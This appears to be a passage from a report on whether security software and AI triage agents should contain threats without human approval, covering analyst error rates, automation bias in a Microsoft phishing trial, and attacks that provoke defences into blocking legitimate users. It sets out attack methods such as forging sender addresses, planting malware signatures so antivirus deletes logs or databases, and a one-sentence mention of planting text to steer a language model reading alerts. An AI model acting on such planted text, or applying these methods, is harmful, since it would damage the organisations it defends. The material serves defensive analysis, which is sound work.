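The earlier cost formula suggests that A1 and M6 could both be right. If wrongly locking an account costs $100 and delay costs $20,000, locking it at once is cheaper whenever the alert has more than a 0.5 percent chance of being real. M6's critical server resembles the production server in the earlier example, where the threshold was about 83 percent.

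A1 and A4 may also differ because of where they work. A1 belongs to an organisation's own SOC, while A4 works for a company that runs security for others. An in-house analyst may know who owns an account and who can unlock it. An analyst at an outside provider may know neither, and the provider could lose a customer over a bad mistake. Thurner and colleagues didn't design their study to compare roles, so this is only a possible explanation.

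The CISOs argued that the number of alerts makes automation essential. M1, the CISO of a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already deployed a language model for parts of incident response. The model triages "impossible traveler" alerts, which appear when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. Triaging these alerts requires much less authority than locking the accounts without approval.

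A majority of participants wanted language models to lean towards false positives, with people making the final check. That preference makes sense only with an approval gate, because software acting alone would lock an account or isolate a machine for each extra false positive. With a gate, each one goes to an analyst who may already have too many requests to review.

Participants recommended more safeguards than they used. Almost all mentioned having the model look up relevant records before it answers, but only one reported doing this. They rated over-reliance as the most serious of the five risks, and a few admitted that they didn't always check a model's output.

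The sample was small, mostly Western European and made up of volunteers who may have been unusually interested in language models. Thurner and colleagues also cite a study by Singh and colleagues, which logged 3,090 queries from 45 analysts over ten months. The analysts mostly used language models to understand what they were seeing, and seldom for high-stakes decisions. Those logs are better evidence of behaviour than interviews or surveys, but they cover only one SOC and only the questions analysts chose to ask.

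### The argument at RSAC 2026

IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) reports the public positions that several executives took on human approval at RSAC, a security industry conference, in March 2026.

Francis deSouza, chief operating officer and president of security products at Google Cloud, said human approval was "just too slow when you have an agentic attack". He has a commercial interest in this claim because he sells the automated alternative. He is right about the fastest intrusions, but when an AI agent attacked Hugging Face, there were hours in which someone could have approved containment.

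Emma Smith, Vodafone's CISO, reached a similar conclusion as a buyer of security products. She said her field relies least on controls that depend on human behaviour and most on automated ones that it can prove over time. She therefore doubted that a human in the loop could be the long-term answer for operations at scale. But her argument depends on the automated controls being proven, and a new automated response doesn't have a track record yet.

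Shaun Khalfan, PayPal's CISO, said the company had already dropped human-led defence in "some high-confidence use cases". IT Brew doesn't specify the use cases, so it's unclear how big a step this was. Freezing customers' accounts, for example, would be a much bigger step than blocking a known malicious address.

David Boda, chief security and resilience officer at the British lender Nationwide Building Society, said he wouldn't let an AI agent lead his defence today. But he considered it part of his job to make that possible, because organised crime would adopt such agents if they became widespread. His position is compatible with PayPal's, since a company can let software run a few well-tested responses without putting an agent in charge.

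Boda spoke on a panel held by Illumio, which sells segmentation (dividing a network into zones to limit an intruder's movement). In Computer Weekly's *AI is widening the asymmetry between attackers and defenders*, Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara said IT teams hesitate to let software quarantine systems because AI lacks information about how this would affect the business. M6's experience with the backups supports him, although Illumio has a commercial interest in the claim because slow human approval gives organisations a good reason to buy its product.

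Randall Degges of the software company Snyk proposed a test for when to stop requiring human approval. A company would log the AI's decisions, have a reviewer check whether they would have made the same ones, and remove the approval step as agreement approached 100 percent. The result would only be as reliable as the reviewer's judgement. The test would also count a disagreement about a laptop the same as one about a payment server, so a company would need a separate score for each kind of action.

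### Factories and hospitals

In a factory, containment can stop a physical process because the computers in an industrial control system run equipment such as pumps and furnaces. Suppose one of these computers, a controller, reads the level in a chemical tank and switches off a pump based on that reading. If security software isolates the controller, the pump might shut down and halt production, or it might keep running without a reading. The outcome depends on the plant's design, which an analyst in the SOC may not know. Reconnecting the controller later won't recover a spoiled batch.

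In a hospital, the harm can reach a patient within minutes. Isolating the computer that collects readings from bedside monitors could keep an alarm from reaching the nurses' station. Disabling a doctor's account could block access to a patient's medication record during treatment. A1's argument fails here because unlocking the account the next day would be too late.

CISA's general advice to consider the mission before containing an incident supports more caution in places such as hospitals and factories. The judgement there also needs a clinician or plant engineer who knows what depends on the affected connection.

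Waiting can do just as much harm, because ransomware can stop the same treatment or production line. If a wrong isolation and a delay in stopping a real attack would each cost $1 million, isolating at once is cheaper on average whenever the alert is more than 50 percent likely to be real. Few security teams could estimate either figure with much confidence, and a dollar amount is a poor measure of harm to a patient.

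The surveys don't show how much less hospitals and factories automate. Only about 24 of Lemon's respondents worked in healthcare, too few for a useful comparison. When Crowley asked whether SOCs support devices such as industrial control systems, building systems and smart sensors, 16 percent of respondents said theirs supports all such systems that are at risk, and 29 percent said some. Many SOCs therefore don't monitor some of this equipment, so they couldn't contain an attack on it even if no human approval were required.

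A factory can sometimes avoid isolating individual controllers by cutting the link between its office and industrial networks. An intruder in the office network then can't use that link to reach the controllers, which can still communicate with each other. Nandakumara, whose company sells the means to separate industrial networks, told Computer Weekly that interest in doing so had grown sharply over the previous 18 months. The separation helps only if the plant can run without the office systems that send it orders and recipes. Its engineers can test that by disconnecting the link during planned maintenance and seeing what stops.

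## How well do people judge the requests they are asked to approve?

An approval gate prevents a wrongful isolation only if the analyst recognises that the request is wrong. It can also stop a correct response, as happened at the US retailer Target in 2013, when intruders installed malware to steal customers' card data. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports that Target's detection software could have deleted the malware automatically, but the company's security staff had switched that function off. The software raised an alarm, and a team in Bangalore passed it to the security operations centre in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.

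### How many alerts there are to judge

For "99% False Positives", Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, five of them in the UK. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools often raise false positives, and 18 agreed that detection and first analysis need a person. The 99 percent in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. Survey respondents' figures varied widely. One reported finding a real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, which matches that estimate, while another reported 50 in every 200.

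The interviewees blamed most of these alerts on "benign triggers", where the detection rule works as designed but the activity it flags has a legitimate reason. One company sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and each sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115.6 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. From December 2020, NCSA's security operations center (SOC) received about 25,000 alerts a day. Software handled 45 percent of these automatically, for example by blocking the address involved, which left about 13,764 a day for a team of nine. If all nine spent eight hours a day only on alerts, each person would have about 19 seconds per alert.

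In that later period, 49 percent of alerts were benign triggers, 27 percent were failed attacks, and Yang and colleagues couldn't explain 24 percent. Successful attacks accounted for 0.01 percent, or 1,114 alerts, and 1,101 of those came from a single intrusion. Because one intrusion can trigger many alerts, an analyst who groups related alerts has far fewer than 13,764 decisions to make, but successful attacks are even rarer than their share of alerts.

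That intrusion began at 03:42 on 10 November 2021, when an attacker entered a database server through an account with no password. The first alert came two minutes later, and an analyst cut the server off at 07:11. The SOC is staffed around the clock. More attacks started outside working hours than during them, but the SOC discovered most attacks during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 a.m.

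People may also be worse at spotting attacks when attacks are rare. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which presents a platform for experiments on security analysts, cites earlier research in which operators performed worse when real events were rare and false alarms were common.

### A shift with 120 requests

In a hypothetical example, one analyst receives 120 approval requests in an eight-hour shift and needs five minutes to judge each one properly. The work would take ten hours, so the analyst can either answer 96 requests and leave 24 for the next shift, or answer all 120 by spending only four minutes on each. If every shift leaves another 24, the backlog reaches 120 after five shifts.

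If breaks, handovers and phone calls take two hours, the analyst can either judge only 72 requests properly or spend three minutes on each of the 120.

Requests also arrive in bursts. If 40 arrive evenly over one hour, an analyst who spends five minutes on each will answer the last one about 140 minutes after it arrived. With LimaCharlie's ten-minute timer, most of the 40 would expire before anyone read them.

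### How often analysts are right

In a 2025 test at a European SOC, analysts also had about five minutes for each case. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 full-time analysts six real cases that their SOC had handled weeks earlier. The analysts used their normal tools, decided whether each alarm was true or false, and wrote down why.

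They got 60 of the 72 decisions right (83 percent), got nine wrong and skipped three. At that rate, the analyst with 120 requests would misjudge or skip about 20.

Two of the six cases were real attacks. The analysts recognised them in 19 of 24 decisions, called them false alarms in four and skipped one. They mistook false alarms for attacks in five of 48 decisions. These results give rough values of 17 percent for m and 10 percent for f, the approver's two error rates in the cost formula.

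The error rates are uncertain for reasons beyond the small sample. Security software had already blocked both attacks, so an analyst might have thought nothing more was needed. One participant wrote that the action "was prevented, it is OK". The paper also classifies a Windows connectivity check as a false alarm, but a footnote describes it as a true alarm.

The analysts were much worse at explaining their decisions. Only 22 of the 60 correct decisions came with a valid explanation. When developers' ordinary traffic triggered an alert, 11 of the 12 analysts judged it correctly, but only one gave a valid reason. Some said the traffic felt normal. That feeling may be reliable for familiar traffic, but it is a weak defence against an intruder who uses the same tools as an administrator.

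Participants' experience and confidence poorly predicted how well they explained their reasoning. One participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest explanations.

### When software suggests the answer

The analysts in that test had no machine recommendation to accept or reject. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which Microsoft tested the effect of such recommendations, using its own phishing triage software. Each of 167 outside security analysts sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 56 saw the AI's verdict and could read its reasons, while a control group of 52 worked without AI. The remaining 59 received the emails in an order chosen by the AI but didn't know the AI had chosen it.

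The AI had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono created some by reversing its verdict and attaching a plausible reason. In each analyst's queue, the AI labeled one harmless email malicious and one malicious email harmless. Microsoft told the first group roughly how often the AI was right.

| AI verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict and agreed | Control group giving the same answer without AI |
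|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 46% | 17% |

Analysts who saw the AI's verdicts followed wrong advice about half the time and rejected correct advice 12 to 14 percent of the time. The AI didn't cause all the wrong answers, since 48 percent of the control group also judged the harmless email malicious. But a wrong "not malicious" verdict made analysts almost three times as likely to miss a malicious email.

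Bono concludes that analysts were not "prone to rubber-stamping" the AI's malicious verdicts. They spent 53 percent more time on malicious emails than the control group did. But each analyst saw only one wrong "malicious" verdict, so the six-point difference from the control group has a margin of error of about 19 points, which is too wide to rule out a substantial effect.

Showing people the AI's verdict can still be worthwhile. If the AI calls 20 emails harmless and one of them is malicious, showing the verdicts would, on average, prevent about four false alarms and add 0.29 missed attacks. This is a net benefit unless one missed attack does more harm than about 14 false alarms.

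The closest parallel to a request to isolate a healthy machine is a wrong "malicious" verdict. An approver who did no better than these analysts would approve about half of such requests. The comparison is loose because participants earned four points for recognising a malicious email and only one for recognising a harmless one, which encouraged them to say "malicious". An analyst who knows that a wrong approval will stop the payroll server might be more careful.

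### How to tell when approval has become a formality

An approval rate near 100 percent is a warning sign, but a careful analyst would also approve nearly every request if nearly every request were right. To tell the difference, a SOC has to compare the rate with what later investigation finds. Suppose an analyst approves 196 of 200 requests, and investigation shows that 40 were wrong. Even if all four refusals were correct, the analyst approved 36 of the 40 mistaken requests.

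In one university SOC, analysts who used an AI assistant included its output in more than 90 percent of their closing reports. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built the assistant during 14 months of fieldwork and offered it to experienced analysts for the last four months. Its tools could only look things up, so analysts were accepting research and draft reports, not containment. The rate shows that they found the output useful, but it doesn't measure how many errors they would have caught.

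Decision times can also suggest whether analysts examined the requests they approved. An analyst who approves an isolation four seconds after opening the request can't have read the alert, looked up the machine and checked for a scheduled test in that time, but may have investigated the alert beforehand. Timing should start when the analyst opens the evidence, because the time from message to answer also includes waiting in a queue, as in the IACD trial.

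The most direct test is whether analysts approve right requests more often than wrong ones. A SOC can measure this by subtracting the share of wrong requests they approve from the share of right requests they approve. If analysts approve everything or answer at random, the difference is zero. For emails that Microsoft's AI called malicious, the difference was 34 percentage points both with and without the AI, so its advice didn't help analysts tell its correct verdicts from its mistakes. For emails it called harmless, the difference was 40 points with the AI and 48 without.

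A SOC could also compare approval rates for strong and weak evidence. If analysts approve 97 percent of isolations when a file is known malware and 96 percent when only its name matches known malware, they probably aren't using the evidence.

Requiring a written reason is a less reliable check. Moosmann and colleagues found that most correct decisions came with a poor explanation or none, so a vague reason in the log doesn't prove that the analyst judged badly.

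### What people know that software doesn't

An analyst may know about a maintenance window, a penetration test or a deadline that isn't recorded in any security tool. All 12 analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study recognised a scheduled vulnerability scan as a false alarm. Eight explained it correctly, using information such as the scanner's entry in the company's asset database.

Other examples come from the interviews by Alahmadi and colleagues. Analysts investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another company, then discovered that the customer had recently bought that company. An automatic block could have cut the connection between the two businesses. Another analyst learned to check customers' working hours after the SOC misread a quiet Friday, because Friday is part of the weekend in some countries.

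At NCSA, this kind of knowledge might have mattered for about 2.5 million of the 6.5 million alerts that led to automatic blocking, or 39 percent, because those alerts turned out to have legitimate explanations. Yang and colleagues give the example of scans by outside security firms, and blocking those may have done little harm. One scanner can also trigger thousands of alerts, so these figures don't measure how many people were harmed.

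An approver also might not have prevented the mistaken blocks. An analyst with 19 seconds couldn't have found the legitimate explanations the way the researchers and two SOC analysts did. They went through the alert categories together and sometimes had to ask users or administrators.

People also often lack the context they need to judge a request. One interviewee's SOC saw a flood of unusual network traffic that the networking team at the next desk couldn't explain. It came from a new security tool that someone had installed without telling the SOC. At NCSA, the most persistent "attacker", active for 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a SOC member had set up to test the blocking system.

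Software can use some of this context once somebody records it. Authorised penetration tests caused 2.7 million of NCSA's alerts, and Yang and colleagues identified them by the testing firms' known addresses. A playbook could run the same check before sending an approval request. Human approval adds more when the relevant fact is new or unrecorded, such as the purchase of a company last week.

### What improves judgement

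Good evidence supports sending people fewer requests as a way to save time. In Microsoft's trial, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute when they reviewed only the emails the AI had labeled malicious. Bono attributes 83 percent of the gain to the shorter queue and 17 percent to the AI's verdicts and explanations.

Bono also reports a 77 percent improvement in a combined measure of accuracy, but this is weak evidence about human judgement. The calculation assumes an error-free AI, which would already have removed every harmless email that an analyst could have wrongly flagged. The shorter queue also removes a safeguard, since analysts no longer review the emails the AI classifies as harmless. Bono sees little benefit in that review, but analysts who did it caught 54 percent of the malicious emails planted among the harmless ones.

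Combining related alerts can also shorten the queue. In a test at a company with more than 50,000 employees, a model described in Roelofs (2024) detected all 592 attacks in the data with two false positives. An approver would have had almost no mistakes to catch, though the model could make more on a new kind of attack.

Showing better evidence with the request should help, but the studies test this less directly. Participants in Moosmann and colleagues' study often complained that information was missing, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the asset database, and they struggled to find it under time pressure. This finding supports adding the machine's purpose and owner to a message like LimaCharlie's.

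Banstola and colleagues found that analysts used their assistant more when they could easily check its output. The assistant presented evidence in the same form as a manual investigation, and a later version added screenshots of each lookup. The finding only covers how much analysts used the assistant, and an analyst can accept a report without checking it because it looks easy to check. An AI-written explanation is weaker support than a screenshot, since the planted errors in Microsoft's trial also came with explanations. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few studies have examined how such signals affect analysts' decisions.

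Planted test cases can measure judgement directly. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposes injecting synthetic attacks into a security operations centre and comparing analysts' reports under two configurations, one of which produces fewer irrelevant alerts. The researchers expected that configuration to help analysts identify attacks but not to improve their investigations of those attacks.

A SOC could test an approval gate in the same way by planting requests to isolate healthy machines, with the isolation step disabled. Six planted requests among 120 would take 30 minutes of the shift at five minutes each. If an analyst approved six of 30 planted requests, the estimated error rate would be 20 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 39 percent. Pooling results across the team would give a useful estimate sooner. The SOC should also plant requests based on real attacks, because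 an analyst who refused every request would make no errors on healthy machines.

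## Can an attacker make the defences shut down the service?

A SOC can plant requests to test its analysts because it knows what sets off its own detection rules. In provoked containment, an outsider works this out too and sets off the rules so that software automatically blocks a connection, locks an account or deletes a file. This turns the organisation's defences against its own users, and the outsider may not need to break in.

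Provoked containment makes the cost formula unreliable, because a SOC usually estimates p from a detector's past alerts. Suppose 99 of a detector's last 100 alerts were real. If an attacker provokes 900 false alerts on top of the next 100, precision falls from 99 percent to about 10 percent. The attacker also chooses the target and the time, so each mistake is likely to cost more than average.

### Three ways to provoke a response

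The first way is to fake the sender's address. Every packet on the internet carries this address, and a sender can write in someone else's if their network provider doesn't check. If a firewall blocks any address that seems to be scanning the network, an outsider can send scanning packets with the address of the company's payroll supplier, and the firewall will cut the supplier off. *Protecting Public-Access Sites Against Distributed Denial-of-Service Attacks* describes a similar weakness in a system that lets the victim of a traffic flood ask distant routers to block it. Someone who sends such a request in another computer's name can cut off some or all of that computer's connections.

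The second way uses failed logins. Many organisations lock an account after a few wrong passwords, so anyone who knows a username can lock out its owner. With a limit of five, 10,000 attempts would lock out 2,000 employees. An administrator can easily undo one accidental lock, but an attacker could lock the administrators' accounts too, or relock every account as soon as someone unlocked it.

The third way is to send a program text that contains a malware signature, a pattern that antivirus software looks for in files. Programs constantly save text from outsiders, such as emails and the names people enter in web forms. The antivirus software may then quarantine the whole file in which the program saved the text, including everyone else's data. An attacker can exploit the same dependence on outside data by planting text to steer a language model that reads alerts.

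### Antivirus-assisted attacks

In *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (2017), Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues measured how many signatures an attacker could use this way. They collected 9,969 malware samples that the open-source scanner ClamAV and four unnamed commercial scanners all detected. By changing parts of each sample and rescanning it, they worked out which bytes each scanner was matching.

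On average, 38 percent of the signatures were simple byte patterns and 54 percent were hashes. The method failed on the other 8 percent. Hashes are of little use to an attacker because a hash of a whole file matches only that file. When the researchers inserted the byte patterns into harmless programs, the scanners flagged 68 percent of them as malware. About a quarter of all signatures therefore made a scanner flag a harmless program. The share of byte patterns that did so ranged from 23 percent for one commercial product to 95 percent for ClamAV.

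Wressnegger and colleagues then demonstrated three attacks, each with a different scanner. In one, ClamAV removed a Linux computer's log of failed logins, which would hide an attempt to guess passwords. In another, a scanner quarantined or deleted a user's stored email. In the third, a scanner blocked access to a browser's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites.

The ClamAV attack works only if an administrator has set the scanner to delete or quarantine files automatically. Requiring human approval at that step would have kept the log in place. The damage also depends on how programs store data. A mail program that keeps each message in a separate file would lose only the attacker's message, but one that keeps all messages in a single file could lose the whole inbox.

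A second vendor's scanner on the mail server may not help, because only about 5 percent of the signatures fully overlapped with another vendor's. The mail server would usually let the message through, and the scanner on the employee's computer would then act on it.

### Allergy attacks

After worms such as Slammer, researchers built systems that picked out suspicious network traffic, wrote signatures from the content it shared and blocked anything that matched, all without human approval. In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, Chung and Mok (2006) showed that an outsider could use what they called an allergy attack to make such a system write a signature that blocks legitimate traffic.

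The researchers tested a system called Autograph, which treats an address as suspicious after too many failed connection attempts. Two attacking computers made themselves look suspicious, then sent fragments of an ordinary request for a web page. They tried this with three pages on their university department's website, running ten rounds for each combination of settings. Whenever the fragments were at least as long as Autograph's minimum signature length, eight or more of the ten rounds produced a signature that would block the page. Many of the signatures would have blocked every web request from Internet Explorer.

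Autograph also had a list of content it must never block, and the researchers had put all three requests on it. The attack still worked because Autograph stored each request in pieces, and a fragment that overlapped two pieces matched neither.

In their experiment, Chung and Mok fed Autograph recorded attack traffic without the background traffic of a live network, though they argued that more attacking computers would overcome that traffic's effect. They analysed eight other systems without testing them. One of these, Vigilante, seemed likely to resist this manipulation because it replays an attack in an isolated environment and blocks only input that would make the attack succeed. The vulnerable systems blocked traffic that matched patterns common to suspicious traffic, even if those patterns had nothing to do with the attack.

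An organisation can check each new signature against a sample of normal traffic before using it, but an attacker can get around this check by targeting a page that hasn't been published yet. If the page's address is predictable, the attacker can target it before any normal traffic contains a request for it. Chung and Mok (2007) later described two more advanced attacks that this check can't stop under common conditions. Comparing signatures with other organisations doesn't solve the problem either, because the attacker can target all the organisations at once.

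### Later tests and real cases

Attackers could still make antivirus software delete legitimate data in 2023. In *EDR = Erase Data Remotely by Cooking Unforgettable (Byte) Signature Dish*, Bar and Cohen (2023) reduced a malware signature to 15 characters and got Microsoft Defender to delete web server logs and whole databases without logging in to the server. Kaspersky's product for Linux did the same. Bar and Cohen work for SafeBreach, which sells attack-simulation software, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

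Other products were harder to trigger. AVG and Avast scanned only certain types of file, and Trend Micro's product reacted only if the signature was at the very start of the file. Products from CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne, which use machine learning, resisted the attack. But SentinelOne's product had failed an earlier test of a different flaw, which let an attacker redirect a deletion to the wrong file. Dark Reading's *For Cyberattackers, Popular EDR Tools Can Turn into Destructive Data Wipers* reports that six of the 11 products in that test were vulnerable.

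Microsoft fixed some of the weaknesses that Bar and Cohen found, including the deletion of databases. It rated the rest as "moderate DOS" (denial of service, an attack that makes a system unavailable) and left them unfixed, according to the slides from a follow-up talk, Black Hat's *EDR Erase Data Remotely Reloaded* (2024). TechRadar's *Windows Defender could be tricked into deleting databases* notes that not everyone agreed with the researchers.

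Confirmed attacks are harder to find than tests. The clearest case involved Tor, a network of volunteers' computers, called relays, that hides who is visiting a website. In October 2024, someone began sending packets that falsely listed the relays' addresses as their source. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Censorship attack against the Tor network* (2024) reports that the attacker targeted decoy computers and networks whose detection software sends complaints, sometimes automatically. The complaints went to the relays' hosting companies, some of which blocked or suspended the relays.

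Accounts of the damage conflict. *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), a post on the Tor Project's blog, says the attack took a few relays offline temporarily and had no effect on users. OCCRP's *Unknown hackers crashed the darknet during the US election* reports that some users lost access and that the attackers boasted of a partial halt. The Tor Project had reason to understate the damage, and the attackers had reason to exaggerate it. The Tor Project said it had helped identify and shut down the source on 7 November, but relay operators replying to the post reported more forged packets afterwards.

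An earlier incident may have been deliberate. In 2014 the Bitcoin blockchain, a record of transactions that users store on their computers, contained the signature of an old virus. Microsoft's antivirus software mistook the blockchain file for malware and removed it. Wressnegger and colleagues say the origin of the incident is unclear.

### Which signals are hard to forge?

A signal is safer to act on if forging it requires as much access as the attacker would need to cause the same harm directly. The table applies this test to seven signals, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to forge.

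| Signal | What an attacker needs to forge it | What the response could harm |
|---|---|---|
| One packet from an address | A network that lets false addresses out | The connection to a partner |
| Several failed logins | A username | An employee's access |
| A malware pattern in stored data | A form, email or other input that a program saves | A log, mailbox or database |
| A program with a suspicious name | An employee who opens a harmless download | That employee's laptop |
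| A completed connection from an address | Control of the address, or of a router on the path | The connection to that address |
| The hash of a whole malware file | A copy of the malware | Usually nothing but the malware |
| A program extracting passwords from memory | The ability to run such a program on the machine | A machine the intruder can already misuse |

LimaCharlie's file-name rule for Mimikatz is therefore much easier to provoke than a rule based on behaviour.

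A completed connection is better evidence of who sent the traffic than a single packet, because the reply to a forged packet goes to the address's real owner and the forger normally never sees it. Osservatorio Nessuno describes the forged Tor traffic as login attempts, but gus's description of it as opening packets is more plausible, since nobody can try a password before the connection is complete. An attacker who controls a router between the two computers can intercept the reply and complete the connection. But *Protecting Public-Access Sites Against Distributed Denial-of-Service Attacks* points out that such a router could drop the traffic instead, so the forgery gains the attacker little.

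The same reasoning applies to an intruder who runs Mimikatz on a payment server to get it isolated, because an intruder with that much control could probably stop the server directly. The reasoning fails when a response affects more than the machine that produced the signal, for example when the software bans a file throughout the company because of one infected laptop.

Requiring two signals makes forgery harder. If an attacker has a 50 percent chance of forging one signal and a 10 percent chance of forging another, the chance of forging both is 5 percent, provided the two are independent. But the software will also miss more real attacks, because they don't always produce both signals. If each signal appears in 90 percent of real attacks, again independently, software that requires both will act on only 81 percent.

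Two signals are independent here if forging one doesn't help the attacker forge the other. Two antivirus scanners aren't independent in this sense, even if their signatures rarely overlap, because an attacker can put a pattern for each in the same message. A better rule would require both a malware pattern in a file and a running program that came from that file, because text in a log or mailbox doesn't normally run.

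Even a good second signal doesn't give complete protection. A system called FLIPS combined a detector of unusual network traffic with a detector on the server that raised no false alarms. Chung and Mok showed in theory how to mislead it, but the attacker would have to send a real exploit, which is more complicated and risky than sending harmless text.

An organisation's own records can also help. Software that follows the low-regret method from Johns Hopkins APL wouldn't automatically block an address the organisation has contacted before, such as a payroll supplier's, however many packets an attacker forged to look as if they came from it.

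### Does human approval solve the problem?

Human approval can stop a single provoked action if the approver knows something that the attacker can't fake. For example, an analyst who recognises an address as the payroll supplier's can phone the supplier before blocking the address. In the Tor case, a relay operator replying to gus's post said that one provider had closed a relay immediately, while another had asked questions first.

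But the attacker controls much of what the approver sees. Analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial often accepted wrong verdicts that came with a plausible explanation, and a skilled attacker could deliberately trigger an alert that is at least as convincing.

A flood of requests is harder to deal with. Suppose an attacker provokes 500 false isolation requests in an hour and also breaks into one more machine, which produces a genuine request. An analyst who spends five minutes on each request can judge 12 in that hour. If the analyst picks them at random, the chance of reaching the genuine one is about 2.4 percent.

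The outcome depends on the default. With an approval gate like LimaCharlie's, most of the requests expire as denials, so the healthy machines stay connected, but the intruder's machine almost certainly does too. With a veto window, the software isolates the intruder's machine along with nearly 500 healthy ones. An attacker who knows the default can therefore use the flood to hide an intrusion or cause an outage. Grouping similar requests would help the analyst, at least until the attacker varied them.

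Chung and Mok doubted that people could check automatically generated signatures if there were many of them and real ones were mixed in. They also wrote that administrators "will simply turn off" such a system if they have to check every signature, but they cited experience for this and gave no data. The trials by Microsoft and by Moosmann and colleagues didn't include a deliberate flood, so there is little direct evidence of how approvers would cope with one.

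### Provoked containment and honest mistakes

In the known cases, accidental false positives have done far more harm than containment provoked by attackers. McAfee's faulty update in 2010 cut computers off from their networks around the world, while the Tor attack, by the Tor Project's count, took a few relays offline. The known cases may undercount provoked containment, because a SOC that finds a log file in quarantine could easily close the case as an ordinary false positive. There don't seem to be reliable figures on how often each happens.

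An attacker who only wants an outage also has simpler methods, such as flooding a website with traffic. Provoking the defences into containment is more attractive to someone who wants to erase evidence, as in the ClamAV demonstration, or to make others shut down a service that is hard to attack directly, as with Tor.

As a rough comparison using the earlier invented costs, a company that wrongly isolates 50 laptops a year at $500 each loses $25,000 a year to honest mistakes. It would lose the same amount on average if attackers provoked one $100,000 outage of its production server every four years. That rate is probably too high for most companies, but a bank or a political organisation with determined enemies might reasonably fear a higher one.

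The tier for most actions should therefore be based on honest mistakes. The exceptions are rules that an outsider can trigger without logging in and that act on something many people share, such as a customer database or a partner's connection. Those rules need a second signal or an approval gate even if they have never misfired, because a clean record may only mean that nobody has tried to trigger them on purpose.

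## What limits the harm when no one approves in advance?

An organisation that lets software act without approval can still limit the damage from a mistake. If a faulty rule cuts off N machines for t hours each, and every hour offline costs h per machine, the loss is roughly:

loss = N × t × h

Partial containment lowers h because the employee can keep working. Expiring blocks and quick reversal lower t, and caps on the number of actions lower N. A trial run can expose the faulty rule before it cuts anything off. Most of these measures also weaken the response to a real attack.

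### Partial containment

In a webcast that SC Media summarised, Dan Brostron of Palo Alto Networks recommended that playbooks reduce a user's privileges, require a new login or put the computer in a restricted "risk state" while an analyst investigates. Palo Alto Networks sells products that do this.

On the laptop running Mimikatz, removing administrator rights could stop the program from reading passwords in memory, and the employee could still use email and the web. Requiring a new login with both the password and a code from the employee's phone would stop an intruder who has only the stolen password. But an intruder who controls the laptop can wait for the employee to log in again and then use that session.

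Partial containment is most useful on machines that are expensive to isolate. In the earlier cost example, wrongly isolating the production server costs $100,000, and waiting for an analyst during a real attack costs $20,000. Suppose a partial measure costs $5,000 if the alert is false and prevents 60 percent of the damage from waiting if it is real. If the alert has a 50 percent chance of being real, full isolation costs $50,000 on average, waiting costs $10,000 and the partial measure costs $6,500. If the measure prevented only 10 percent of the damage, it would cost $11,500 on average, and the SOC would do better to wait. These figures are invented, and a SOC would rarely know what percentage of the damage a partial measure would prevent.

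### Blocks that expire

A block can be set to expire at a certain time unless someone renews it. Microsoft's new automatic isolation works this way, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*, and staff can release a machine earlier.

Suppose the timer is four hours and the software isolates a laptop at 20:00 on a Friday. The isolation ends at midnight. The employee may never notice if the alert was false, but if it was real, the malware can use the network again when nobody is in the office. Like an approval gate that treats silence as a denial, expiry leaves a real infection uncontained if nobody responds, though it does so four hours later.

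Software can instead end a block when the reason for it ends. Clubic's *Microsoft Defender va pouvoir protéger les systèmes vulnérables* (2026) describes a new Defender feature, vulnerability shielding, that restricts access to a vulnerable system and lifts the restrictions once staff install the patch. But a restriction could last for years if nobody installs the patch.

A block can also start late. If a laptop is offline when Defender tries to isolate it, Defender keeps trying for up to three days, according to trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026). An employee who closes a laptop on Friday evening could lose network access on Monday morning because of an alert from the previous week.

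### Caps on actions per hour

In an example with invented figures, a new rule wrongly matches all 10,000 of a company's computers at 09:00, and each computer isolated costs the company $500. Without a cap, the software isolates all of them within minutes, and the loss is $5 million. With a cap of 20 isolations an hour, it isolates 20 computers at 09:00 and another 20 at 10:00. The loss is then $10,000 if someone notices the mistake and stops the rule at 09:45, or $20,000 if they stop it at 10:15.

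The cap only slows the damage, so someone still has to notice it. If the rule arrives at 18:00 on a Friday and nobody looks until 08:30 on Monday, the software will have isolated 1,260 computers.

A cap based on a simple count also gives a payment server the same weight as a laptop. Containment might isolate every computer in a hospital's pharmacy without reaching the cap, so the hospital needs lower limits for important machines and for each department. If all rules share one cap, a faulty rule can use up the hour's allowance and leave none for a real intrusion, and an attacker could use it up deliberately.

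Suppose ransomware starts on one of the company's computers at 02:00, and the number of infected machines doubles every ten minutes. The software detects it at 03:00, when it has reached 64 machines. Without a cap, the software isolates all 64 and the outbreak ends. With the cap, it isolates 20 and leaves 44 connected. At the same rate of growth, those 44 infected machines become about 2,800 by 04:00, when the cap allows another 20 isolations.

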